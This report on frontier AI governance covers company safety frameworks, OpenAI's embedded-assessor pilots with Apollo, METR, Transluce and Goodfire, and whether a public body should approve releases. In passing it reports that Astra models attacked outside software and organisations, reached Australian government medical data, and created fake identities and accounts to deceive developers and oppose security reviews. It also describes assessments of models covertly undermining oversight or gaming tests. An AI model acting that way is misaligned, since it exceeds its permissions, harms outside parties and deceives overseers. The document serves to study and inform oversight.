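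The Future of Life Institute compared five of the frameworks in 2025 without scoring them, and drew attention to xAI's unusual use of numerical limits. xAI's model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are more exact than a word such as "severe", but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would still pass the second. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the biology and chemistry result, because xAI used an internal set of questions. The institute found that xAI had not connected the limits to any scenario of harm or to any particular safeguards, so a model could meet both without anyone knowing how much risk remained.

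At least three of those five frameworks are out of date, because Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all issued new versions between February and April 2026. OpenAI's version of April 2025 still appears to be in force. The new versions might score higher or lower. Meta now names the officers who decide, which could raise its 15% for governance. Anthropic's score for reducing risks could fall, because it has dropped the fixed safeguards for future models that probably earned it some of its 41%.

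### Commenting and testing

The weakest form of participation is commenting on a company's own account. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report took this form because the reviewers relied on the company's document and Anthropic's chief executive had already approved it.

METR had more access and information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to the company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than before each release. This lets it examine models that the public may never see, but a company could release a dangerous model between two reports.

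Outside assessors' comments can still have an effect when the assessors have no formal power. A METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Testing a model before release gives outsiders their own evidence. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions and the final candidates of o3 to testers including the UK and US government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. For GPT-5, outside tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. These tests can find things the company missed. OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra had produced no attacks on outside software projects. The UK institute saw such attacks in simulations,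 but OpenAI still decided what to do about the result.

Even a thorough test of the finished model comes too late to catch incidents during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier. A model's danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a tester who receives only the model can't check those procedures.

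### Assessors inside OpenAI

To address these problems, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September, saying evaluators would have "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for such work.

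One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Computer security researchers often also delay publication, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify if assessors find that a model already on the market should not have been released.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms.

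| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | In the first stage, selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what its tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the models did, and monitoring records |
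| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of the tests | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The models' internal activity, to help monitor and correct training runs | A place for its researchers, who use Goodfire's own platform |

The assessors have different amounts of freedom. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo has four claims to check, including that training gave models no incentive to undermine oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this approach, in which the developer explains why it thinks a model is safe and the assessor tries to confirm or refute that explanation. Goodfire mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers so that they can make improvements. Mowshowitz thought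 Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than an independent assessment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one access agreement. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, so readers can see what it couldn't examine. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

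Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might discourage employees from raising concerns about a model. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

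Transluce takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee has the power to review the leadership's decisions, though it is still part of OpenAI.

**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Individual staff members need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's general protocol also includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. In other kinds of auditing, a cool-off period is the time an auditor must wait before taking a job with a client. A rule like this seems necessary here because OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

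**Publication.** Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

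Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. The board committee will get the complete report, but the public will read only about models already on sale.

### A dispute over scope

Within three weeks, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of their pilot. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months studying training, testing and internal use. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

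The difference could determine whether Apollo can answer its main question, which is whether the finished model would work against its developer. A model might learn nothing harmful in one part of its training and something harmful in the next, so Apollo could study the first part perfectly and still not have an answer. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive result.

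Apollo can at least tell the public about the restrictions on its assessment, because it insisted on the right to describe the conditions of its work. Without that right, readers might have thought the assessment was broader than it was. But disclosing the restrictions doesn't remove them, and OpenAI could still cite the pilot as evidence of outside scrutiny.

None of the published terms lets an assessor stop or delay a release. OpenAI's leadership could still do so in response to a serious finding, as could its board, which can reverse a decision. Even this influence is uncertain, because findings may come too late. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, one day after announcing the pilots, so the pilots' findings could not affect that release. Apollo had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings had little influence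 on the company's decisions.

### The case against leaving it to the company

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thought OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and deserved credit, but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's at all.

He argues mainly from incentives. Having the best model is worth a great deal of money, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. A company that resists this pressure once may give in next time, and its rivals may not resist at all, especially those that are behind and have the most to gain from a quick release. One good decision by one developer is therefore weak evidence about the system as a whole.

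Jackson also had specific reasons to doubt OpenAI. Its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and after the agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. OpenAI also planned to build later models on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public had to take the company's word that it would fix the problems safely. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

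Under a system of public approval, OpenAI would have needed permission to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but could still have cancelled it without asking anyone. A commenter who replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release a model it had created missed this point. Examples of companies wisely holding models back therefore don't count against a public examiner, which would be useful when a company wrongly wants to release one.

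### The case for company authority

The strongest reason to leave decisions with companies is that they know the most about their models. SB 53 relies on this knowledge, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Under the law, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report also warns that because AI changes quickly, early rules may entrench bad policy, although waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

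A developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to involve it in the release decision, but a weaker reason to give it the final word. Drug companies know more about their products than regulators do, but they still have to submit their evidence for approval. Much of an AI developer's advantage also comes from controlling outsiders' access to information. If OpenAI let assessors read internal messages and question any employee, they would know more, and the argument for leaving the decision to OpenAI would be weaker.

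The need for speed is a better argument for letting companies decide when to restrict work on a model than when to release one. In August, OpenAI began restricting work on Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out a Critical capability. A public body that had to hold a hearing first might have taken weeks. Approving a release is less urgent, because waiting mostly means lost revenue and later benefits for users. Companies could keep the power to halt work immediately, while a slower body decided whether to approve releases. This arrangement would work badly only if delays were long enough to deprive defenders of tools they needed against attackers who already had similar models.

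### Would a second decision-maker help?

A public examiner could reduce mistakes even if it were less skilled than the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and an examiner wrongly approves 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 3% of dangerous models get past both.

But if the examiner only reads the company's test results, it will tend to miss what the company missed, and the figure could stay close to 10%. However skilled it is at reading reports, an examiner therefore needs its own tests and enough access to run them.

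The extra check also holds back more safe models. If the company wrongly holds back 5% of safe models, the examiner wrongly holds back 20%, and their mistakes are independent, together they would block or delay 24% of safe models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do. The check probably isn't worthwhile for a minor update to a weak chatbot, but it could easily be for a model that could help cause thousands of deaths.

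### Finding a capable examiner

The last argument for company authority is that no public body is ready to take over. The European Commission can already restrict a model, but its evaluation unit began enforcement with 36 staff. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a similar problem in the United States and elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute's work on Astra shows that a government can do this work well. Jackson recounts that, besides finding the simulated attacks, the institute saw Astra create fake identities to deceive developers and use fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The institute had the expertise to discover this but no authority over the release. It published its report on the simulated attacks on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI released the model, though the system card had already included the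 main figures.

The 2026 proposals differ mainly in how much authority they would give such a body. Jackson's would let governments refuse a release. The Carnegie report focuses on checking companies' claims. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that officials learn of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Its approach is already spreading, since SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. The report also predicts that many governments will want assurance about safety testing before they allow a model's deployment, which would bring them closer to Jackson's position.

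It is easier for a public body to start with verification, because it can build up staff and methods before its mistakes can block a product. But a body that can only verify can do little when a company accurately discloses a serious risk and releases the model anyway. It would need at least the power to delay a release until it finished its tests, because otherwise it may get its best evidence after the public has started using the model.

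Either kind of body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. After working on the Carnegie report, co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, joined OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53.
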